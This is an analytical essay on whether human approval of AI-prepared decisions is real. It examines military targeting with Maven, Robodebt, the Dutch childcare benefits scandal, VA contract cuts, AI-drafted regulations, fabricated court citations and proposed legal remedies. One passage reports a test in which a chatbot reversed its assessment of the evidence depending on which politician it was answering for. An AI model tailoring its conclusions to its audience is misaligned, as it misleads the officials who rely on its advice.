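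Little public data exists to test these claims. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined Somalia, where the US military introduced an early version of Maven's image recognition in December 2017. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except those in the last row, which follow from the others.

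| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths corresponded to the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but that difference could be due to chance.

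The figures cannot show that Maven caused either increase, partly because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it had let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and more deaths without any AI. The figures are evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia visibly safer, though there might have been even more deaths without it.

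Shabibi also describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle near the compound, which people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he was telling the truth, the detection was correct, and the fatal mistake was about who was in the vehicle, which a person still had to judge.

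Some targeting experts want more automation in response to Minab. The Decoder reports that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. The Pentagon has since announced a similar programme of AI agents. Such a check might well have flagged a school with its own website. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders had already received warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Another alert would help only if it blocked the strike until somebody had investigated, and if a commander in a hurry could not switch it off.

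## Approving AI-prepared benefit, enforcement and legal decisions

Civilian agencies have also gone ahead despite warnings, and official inquiries have examined two such cases in detail. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to claim debts from people who had received benefits, and the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to help choose which families to check. Neither used the kind of AI that agencies are adopting now.

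### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real income unless they could show otherwise. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the department concludes that she earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and demands money back, although she reported everything correctly.

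Staff had compared the same records for years, but only to decide which files needed a closer look. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made employers supply payment details. The new scheme's designers wanted as little staff involvement as possible. After September 2016 the online system sent 20,000 notices a week, and the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so people would have to respond online. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had been through the system, had debts based on averaging.

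No one approved most of these debts. But in the scheme's first version, which began in July 2015, staff handled the cases, and some of them objected. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, complained to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that no debt existed. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her as writing, "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act." A year later the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, told staff that the department had not changed how it calculated debts. Taylor wrote back that Campbell was being misled.

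Senior officials met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions. The Canberra Times reported that she retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with the concerns of Taylor and another whistleblower, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*.

Officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, had objected before the scheme began. In November 2014 David Mason, a policy director, called the proposal flawed because the law required the department to assess income fortnightly. In January 2015 two more managers warned that it needed new legislation or was probably unlawful. Scott Morrison, the minister who put the proposal to Cabinet in March, had earlier signed a note saying that legislation was needed. But the proposal Cabinet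 received said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging, so it did not alert his colleagues to the problem.

An official who objected to the scheme once did not necessarily remain a check on it. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, emailed her own concerns about averaging in January 2015. Two years later, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), she intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme.

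In early 2017, after the press reported many wrong debts, the responsible minister added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as saying that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Putting a human back did not solve the problem because the department kept using averaging, in between 52% and 66% of its debt calculations over the next three financial years. The method was unlawful, and even a careful official could not change that by correcting wrong figures in individual files.

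The scheme ended after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.75 billion in debts.

Holding people responsible took much longer. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. Only the four who still worked in the public service could be sanctioned, and their penalties ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions. The New Daily (2024) reported 12 breaches by Campbell and 13 by her successor, Renée Leon.

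The taskforce repeatedly saw very senior leaders blame their peers, superiors and junior staff for their own inaction. It rejected that defence, reasoning that leaders remain accountable for work they delegate. In this case, therefore, the inquiry did not leave the blame with the people nearest the system, where Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone predicts it will fall.

In March 2026, more than 11 years after Mason's email, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson and another official, Mark Withnell, had engaged in corrupt conduct. It cleared four others, including Campbell and Morrison. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial. If officials had expected such a slow and uncertain process, fear of blame would have given them only a weak reason to object in 2015.

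### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefits, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The authority treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these staff got no explanation of why the model had picked an application. They could read a family's papers but couldn't tell whether the suspicion was based on anything in them.

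The model only helped choose whom to check. People, and the rules they applied, caused much of the harm. For years the authority reclaimed a family's whole benefit over small errors, such as parents failing to pay part of their own contribution, and the highest administrative court upheld this rule. A reviewer who understood the score perfectly would still have had to apply it.

Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, examined how it had treated families who had used one childminding agency. In a March 2017 memo, she concluded that the authority had acted culpably and should compensate the families. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In a debate transcript published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the MP Luc Stultiens lists the memo among the warnings that officials ignored. Palmen later became the junior minister responsible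 for compensating the parents.

In December 2020 a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives published its findings in *Unprecedented injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte formed another government a year later. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

According to the Dutch House of Representatives, a second inquiry concluded in 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens. That may well be accurate, since parliament passed the law and judges upheld its harsh application. But it is close to the collective approach that Thompson criticises, because when three branches share the blame, the public learns little about who should have acted on Palmen's memo.

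### Marking contracts for cancellation

In 2025 officials used a language model to help decide which contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) should cancel. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and interviewed Sahil Lavingia, who wrote it. Lavingia was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, then run by Elon Musk, and had no experience in health care or government. He started on March 17 and finished the first version on his second day, using AI to help write it.

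The tool processed roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning inessential. It also valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica explained in a second article that the tool marked even internet service for cancellation because its instructions were to spare only work that directly supported patient care.

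Lavingia said that he only passed on the list, that the department cancelled nothing "without human review," and that VA staff corrected some of the tool's errors. A VA spokesman said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. The department had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total when ProPublica reported, so most of the flagged contracts had survived until then. This gives some support to the claims of human review.

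Other evidence casts doubt on how much the reviews achieved. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. Many employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. If they are right, an official who disagreed with a cancellation might not have known whom to persuade.

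Staff did defend contracts earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, but with little time or space to make their case. One recalled having only a few hours to justify a service, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters, or about 40 words. Managers set these limits, not AI, which is a reason to doubt that removing the tool would have made the reviews much better. Two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, ProPublica reported.

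### Drafting regulations

An official who approves a draft regulation has to judge its wording, its legal basis and what it leaves out. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said the department did not need perfect rules, only "good enough" ones, and that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

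Some of the staff told journalists anonymously that they objected to the plan. They argued that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and past court decisions, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits or injuries. They had written rules themselves, so they knew which parts of the work the software would replace. They were objecting to the plan as a whole, not refusing to sign a particular rule.

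A regulation normally gets more outside scrutiny than the benefits order would. The White House reviews important drafts, and the public can usually comment before a rule takes effect. Airlines, unions and safety groups may notice a mistake that the approving official missed. They are less likely to notice it if the department issues more drafts than they have time to read.

Reviewers may also not know why a draft takes the position it does. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) describes small tests with prompts like those officials might write. Changing which politician the answer was for could reverse the model's assessment of the evidence, even when the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. An approver who sees only the finished text would not know that a different prompt might have produced the opposite advice.

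### Errors in court papers

Judges have been less willing than agencies to accept that only the person who used the software is responsible. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama prisoner sued the state's former prisons commissioner, whom a private law firm defended on the state's behalf. One of the firm's lawyers used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions and did not check them, and the cited cases did not exist. The colleagues whose names were on the filings missed this, and the prisoner's lawyers discovered it.

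Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded the lawyer who had used ChatGPT and two others whose names appeared in the signature blocks, removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar. She considered a fine too weak, since fines and embarrassment had not stopped other lawyers from doing the same. Trusting a colleague did not excuse the two who had not used ChatGPT. The result resembles Justice Scalia's reading of Rule 11, although Manasco relied on the court's own power to punish misconduct.

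The case is a good example of people being blamed for what they signed, but signing did not make anyone check the citations. All three were experienced lawyers, and warnings about invented citations had been in the news for two years.

Judges have also issued AI-prepared rulings that contained errors. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious mistakes. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Wingate said he would require a second reviewer and printed copies of every case cited.

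### Human review as an exemption

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) argues that some of its AI systems need fewer safeguards because a human is present. White House policy from April 2025 requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including an assessment of its effects, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

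In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, reports that DHS has declined to classify several tools as high-impact, although the policy presumes that they are. DHS says it does not rely fully on their output. Froude gives the example of surveillance towers on the border, which detect people, vehicles and animals, and alert agents to anything likely to be a person. DHS says that the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that the agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

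DHS has a reasonable point that an alert is not an arrest. An agent who arrives and finds a cow can see that the system was wrong. But the policy requires only that the output be *a* principal basis, not the sole one, so it can still apply when a human makes the final decision. A tower's alert could be the main reason for sending an agent even if the agent then decides independently whether to detain anyone.

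The Dutch civil servants in the school-board experiment usually overruled a score when better evidence was beside it, so Froude goes too far in suggesting that nobody can review an AI's output independently after seeing it. It would be more useful to check how often DHS officers reject an output, and what other evidence they have when they do. If the department cannot provide this information, its claim of human review could become agency laundering, with the officer's presence hiding the system's influence.

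### What volume does to review

Even an official with full access to the records and a strong sense of responsibility needs time to read them. The table shows how long one person would need, assuming two minutes per benefit case or notice and 20 minutes per contract.

| Work to review | Items | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefits order | 4,000 | 2 minutes | 133 hours |
| One week of Robodebt notices | 20,000 | 2 minutes | 667 hours |
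| The VA's contracts | 76,000 | 20 minutes | 25,333 hours |

At two minutes per name, the benefits director would need more than three 40-hour weeks to review one order. In a four-hour evening, the director could spend only 3.6 seconds on each name. Reviewing the Robodebt notices at two minutes each would occupy about 17 full-time officials every week, and that would not be enough time to telephone an employer about each one. President Trump's order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA would have needed about 158 people doing nothing else to read all of its contracts in that time.

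Senior officials also have other demands on their time. One official the Robodebt taskforce investigated received an average of 4,000 emails a month, which would take 133 hours at two minutes each. The taskforce heard "busyness" given as an excuse in many of its inquiries, almost always by senior executives. It accepted that the problem was real but said a senior official who puts volume before quality risks breaching the code.

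A high volume of files may also make officials worse at reviewing them over time. Spatola describes research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became less able to detect even obvious errors. He argues that routine acceptance is a rational response to deadlines and productivity targets. If so, an agency that measures its director by the number of files cleared may encourage the director to approve them without reading them.

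In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left too few staff and too little contract support. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

Rojas was talking about AI agents on computer networks, not about benefits or legal decisions. He would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had analysed its networks and managed the risks. He also wanted continuous monitoring and more regulation of AI. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

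Rojas's safeguards suit his own field better than they would suit the benefits agency. Network monitoring can detect an agent that opens a database without permission, but not one that stays within its permissions and stops the wrong person's payments. Rojas is at least candid about the lack of staff. An agency that gives its director 3.6 seconds for each name has much the same shortage but does not acknowledge it.

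### Who objected, and why

Few of the known objections in these cases came from someone whose only role was to approve the output.

| Case | Who objected | How they knew | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, before launch | Policy officials | Knew the legislation | Averaging did not follow the law |
| Robodebt, in operation | Colleen Taylor | Worked on the files | Evidence showed that no debt existed |
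| Dutch childcare benefits | Sandra Palmen | Examined the cases as a lawyer | The authority had acted culpably |
| VA contracts, before the AI tool | Staff asked to justify contracts | Used or managed the services | The department needed them |
| Draft regulations | Transportation staff | Had written rules themselves | The work needed expertise and care |
| Alabama court filings | None of the lawyers who signed | Had not checked the citations | – |

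Taylor's job was the closest to an approver's, since she processed claims by a method that others had chosen. She could object because she saw evidence in the files that contradicted the result, and she remembered how staff used to check it. Only the Transportation staff objected to automation itself. The others objected to a false debt, an unlawful method or the loss of a service they needed, much as Reuveni and Cheung objected to particular claims in the papers they had to sign.

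Many smaller objections, such as that of a VA employee who corrected a contract's value and removed it from the list, probably went unrecorded, as with refusals to sign. But most of the known objections came from people who had some other knowledge of the work.

Even that knowledge helps only if cases reach the people who have it. Taylor raised her concerns in early 2016, while staff still handled the cases. The online system went live that July, and its designers intended most cases never to reach an officer who could raise the same concerns.

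## Rules and designs meant to keep the approver responsible

An approver who sees only a finished list lacks the kind of evidence that let Colleen Taylor object to false Robodebt debts. Lawmakers and designers have tried to make up for this with duties, prompts and legal tests of whether a review was real. Most of these remedies are meant to help an official notice errors or feel responsible for them, but few make it safer to refuse approval.

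### Answering for accuracy

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people rely less on a computer aid when they expect to answer for their work. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed wrong advice less often than people accountable only for tracking a target or for nothing.

Judging a director by the number of files cleared is the same mistake as holding people accountable for tracking. The agency could instead recheck a random sample of approved names each month and review any mistakes with the director.

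Telling officials they will be held accountable might not work on experienced staff. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried this with professional pilots in *Automation Bias* and found no significant effect. Perhaps the pilots' sense of responsibility came from their training and careers, and an experimenter's instructions could add little to it.

Accountability can also make judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details. Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people tend to shift towards the views of whoever they answer to, if they know those views, and think more carefully if they don't. The director knows that the minister wants savings, so it would be better for the director to answer to an auditor with no stake in the savings.

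### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Some designs hide the machine's answer until the user has recorded their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two similar ones, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them ask for it. The 199 participants were choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

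People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may resist good advice. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. A director who did the same might catch more wrongful terminations but also block more correct ones.

People who make a correct judgment before seeing an AI's recommendation can still abandon it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI. In 38 of 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert abandoned a correct assessment for a wrong recommendation. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

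The benefits director could use this design on a random sample of the list. Judging 100 claimants from their records, at two minutes each, would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If 3% of the names on the list were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The director could then compare these judgments with the list and send the whole list back if they differed. This only works if the agency lets the director open the records.

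Before reading an AI-written memo, a lawyer could similarly list the cases and objections she expects to find in it. That might reveal a missing precedent, but it requires her to know the subject already.

### Reasons, questions and warnings

When only people who disagree with the machine must give written reasons, as Kentucky required of its judges, approval becomes the easier choice. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of American doctors, who risk being flagged as "overprescribers" and even losing their licences if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system.

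An agency could remove the imbalance by requiring reasons for approvals too. A director who has to write why a claimant no longer qualifies must at least look at her case. But spending one minute writing reasons for each of 4,000 names would take about 67 hours, and a director short of time could have a language model write them.

Jovchevski and colleagues favour what they call a reflection machine, software that poses questions to the user. Haselager and colleagues have proposed such tools for medicine, where the software might point out inconsistent data or prompt the doctor to consider what else could explain a patient's symptoms. In the benefits agency, it might prompt the official to explain why a claimant's recorded income doubled in one month.

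Jovchevski and colleagues think users are less likely to defer to the questioning software, because it gives no answer to defer to. However, it could direct attention away from mistakes. If its questions cover 40 of the 4,000 names, the director may assume that the other 3,960 are correct. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research suggesting that such prompts can strengthen critical thinking, but they accept that users need at least some spare time for the prompts to work.

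They also propose warnings, called defeaters, that tell users when an output may be unreliable and require them to evaluate it. People can bypass such warnings, as American commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike. General information about a system's weaknesses can even backfire. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might err, although they had been told that it made twice as many errors as they did.

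Changing the available choices may do more to make the director feel responsible. In the drone experiment, people felt less responsible only when they had a single option. An agency could let the director strike out names or hold part of the list, rather than only approve or reject the whole list. These choices must have real effects. A "query this name" button would be the kind of false choice that Faas and colleagues warn against if the payments stopped anyway.

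### Article 14 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

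The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them until December 2027 for uses such as benefits.

Awareness of automation bias may help less than lawmakers hope, since training did not help Skitka's participants notice more of the events their automated aid had missed. Article 14 also sets no minimum review time. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it normally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though national law can waive this in policing and border control.

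In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a person who had been refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated their score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. European data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores.

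The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA could have avoided the rules by leaving the final decision to a lender that had no access to its scoring method. By the Court's reasoning, the director's approval would not necessarily make the system's list a human decision.

The SCHUFA ruling makes it important to know how often people depart from a score. But a director who approved every name for a year might have trusted the system blindly or checked a list that was always right. An auditor could find out which by adding known mistakes to a test list. The case involved two organisations, so its reasoning may apply less directly to an agency that produces its own scores.

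### The American military standard

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. This leaves flexibility for different situations, since a crew defending a ship against incoming missiles has less time for judgment than people planning an attack on a building.

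Such a standard does little to ensure that the person judging knows enough or heeds warnings. The directive also concerns weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets for people to approve.

### Colorado's presumption

On November 19, 2026, Colorado's attorney general adopted rules that make organisations prove that a human review was real. The law behind them takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the adopted text, quoted by the recruiter Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, if an AI system scores, ranks or recommends a job candidate and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The law's duties then apply.

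In an example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hired the top-ranked candidate.

Relevant evidence includes an independent analysis of substantial information other than the AI's output, and enough time, authority and expertise to carry it out. A decision that went against the AI's recommendation also counts. This gives employers a reason to value staff who disagree with the system, though some might reject an occasional recommendation just to have a rejection on record.

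California's regulations for businesses, which take effect on the same day, take nearly the opposite approach. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover a system only if a business uses it to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Both states therefore consider the quality of the review, but Colorado starts by presuming that the system influenced the decision.

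Colorado's law covers decisions about essential government services and public benefits as well as jobs. Under a presumption like this one, the benefits agency would need to show what the director had read besides the list. An evening spent reading the list without the claimants' records would be poor evidence of an independent review. However, the law excludes tools used solely to summarise, draft or present information for human review, so it could leave out some software that prepares an official's papers.

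The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft, required organisations to tell people who lose out what part the system and any human reviewer played. That would make it harder to give a claimant and a judge different accounts of who decided. According to Staney, the adopted rules require that a rejected candidate who asks for a human review get one within 45 days, without help from AI.

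Nobody knows yet how well this will work. Staney noted in early December that the rules were not final and that a court had paused enforcement while it considered a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation.

### Cost and blame

Businesses object that real review is expensive. AFSA (2026), an association of lenders, told Colorado that its members would need qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and a way to document their reviews, possibly with less than two months to prepare. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had published no estimate of the costs, and asked for at least a year to prepare.

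The complaint about timing is reasonable, but the lenders' list is close to what Crootof and colleagues think a person needs before others can fairly blame them for a decision. An organisation that can't provide those things can't carry out a real review, whatever the rules require. Public agencies that have cut their staff face the same problem, and a new duty does not give them more reviewers.

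CCIA, a technology industry group, wanted Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a human keeps full authority over the decision, even when that person consults the tool's output (CCIA, 2026). Authority alone is a poor test for exempting a tool, because the benefits director has full authority but only 3.6 seconds for each name.

Duties can also create scapegoats, as Green and Elish would expect, because an agency can blame the overseer it named and trained. Colorado's kind of evidence would strengthen the case against a director if it showed that the director had a week and access to every file. If it showed that the director had one evening and no access, it would instead implicate the leaders who set the deadline.

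### Tests on real officials

Most experiments on these remedies used people who were not officials, and they usually measured errors or feelings instead of refusals.

| Remedy | Step it mainly affects | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability for accuracy | Noticing | Volunteers in a simulator; airline pilots |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Noticing | Online volunteers; veterinary radiologists |
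| Explaining the recommendation | Noticing | Israeli military personnel in a simulation |
| More than one real option | Feeling responsible | Online volunteers |
| Reasons required only for overriding | Willingness to act | Kentucky judges |

The Kentucky study is the only one in the table that covers officials' real decisions, and it cannot separate the effect of having to give reasons from the effect of the recommendation. No comparable study seems to have tested whether Article 14, the SCHUFA ruling, the Pentagon's directive or Colorado's presumption changes how often officials refuse.

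A government could run such a test without putting claimants at risk by giving officials practice files containing known mistakes, having half the officials judge a sample first, and counting how many files each group sent back. Because officials would know that practice files carry no consequences, the test would reveal more about whether they notice mistakes than about whether they have the courage to act on them.

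### Protection for people who refuse

None of the four legal standards directly protects an approver who refuses to approve an action. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to reject an output, but it does not stop an agency from demoting a director who misses a deadline by doing so. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but this may not help a director who returns a list without reporting anything.

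American law protects federal employees who refuse an order to break a law, rule or regulation. This would help a director who could show that the order was unlawful, but it is less clear that it would help one who refuses because nobody has checked the names on the list, since they might turn out to be correct.

Colorado's August draft required anyone reviewing a contested decision to be independent, able to change the outcome and not a subordinate of the original decision-maker, the law firm Seyfarth reports. These requirements bear on the pressure to agree, but the draft required human review only where it was commercially reasonable, and the review would start after the decision had harmed someone.

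The benefits director needs protection before the payments stop. Under Britain's system of ministerial directions, an accounting officer can object on the record, and the minister must answer for going ahead. An agency could adopt a smaller version by letting the director return any list that nobody has checked, without the delay counting against them. A minister who still wanted to stop the payments that night would have to order it in writing.
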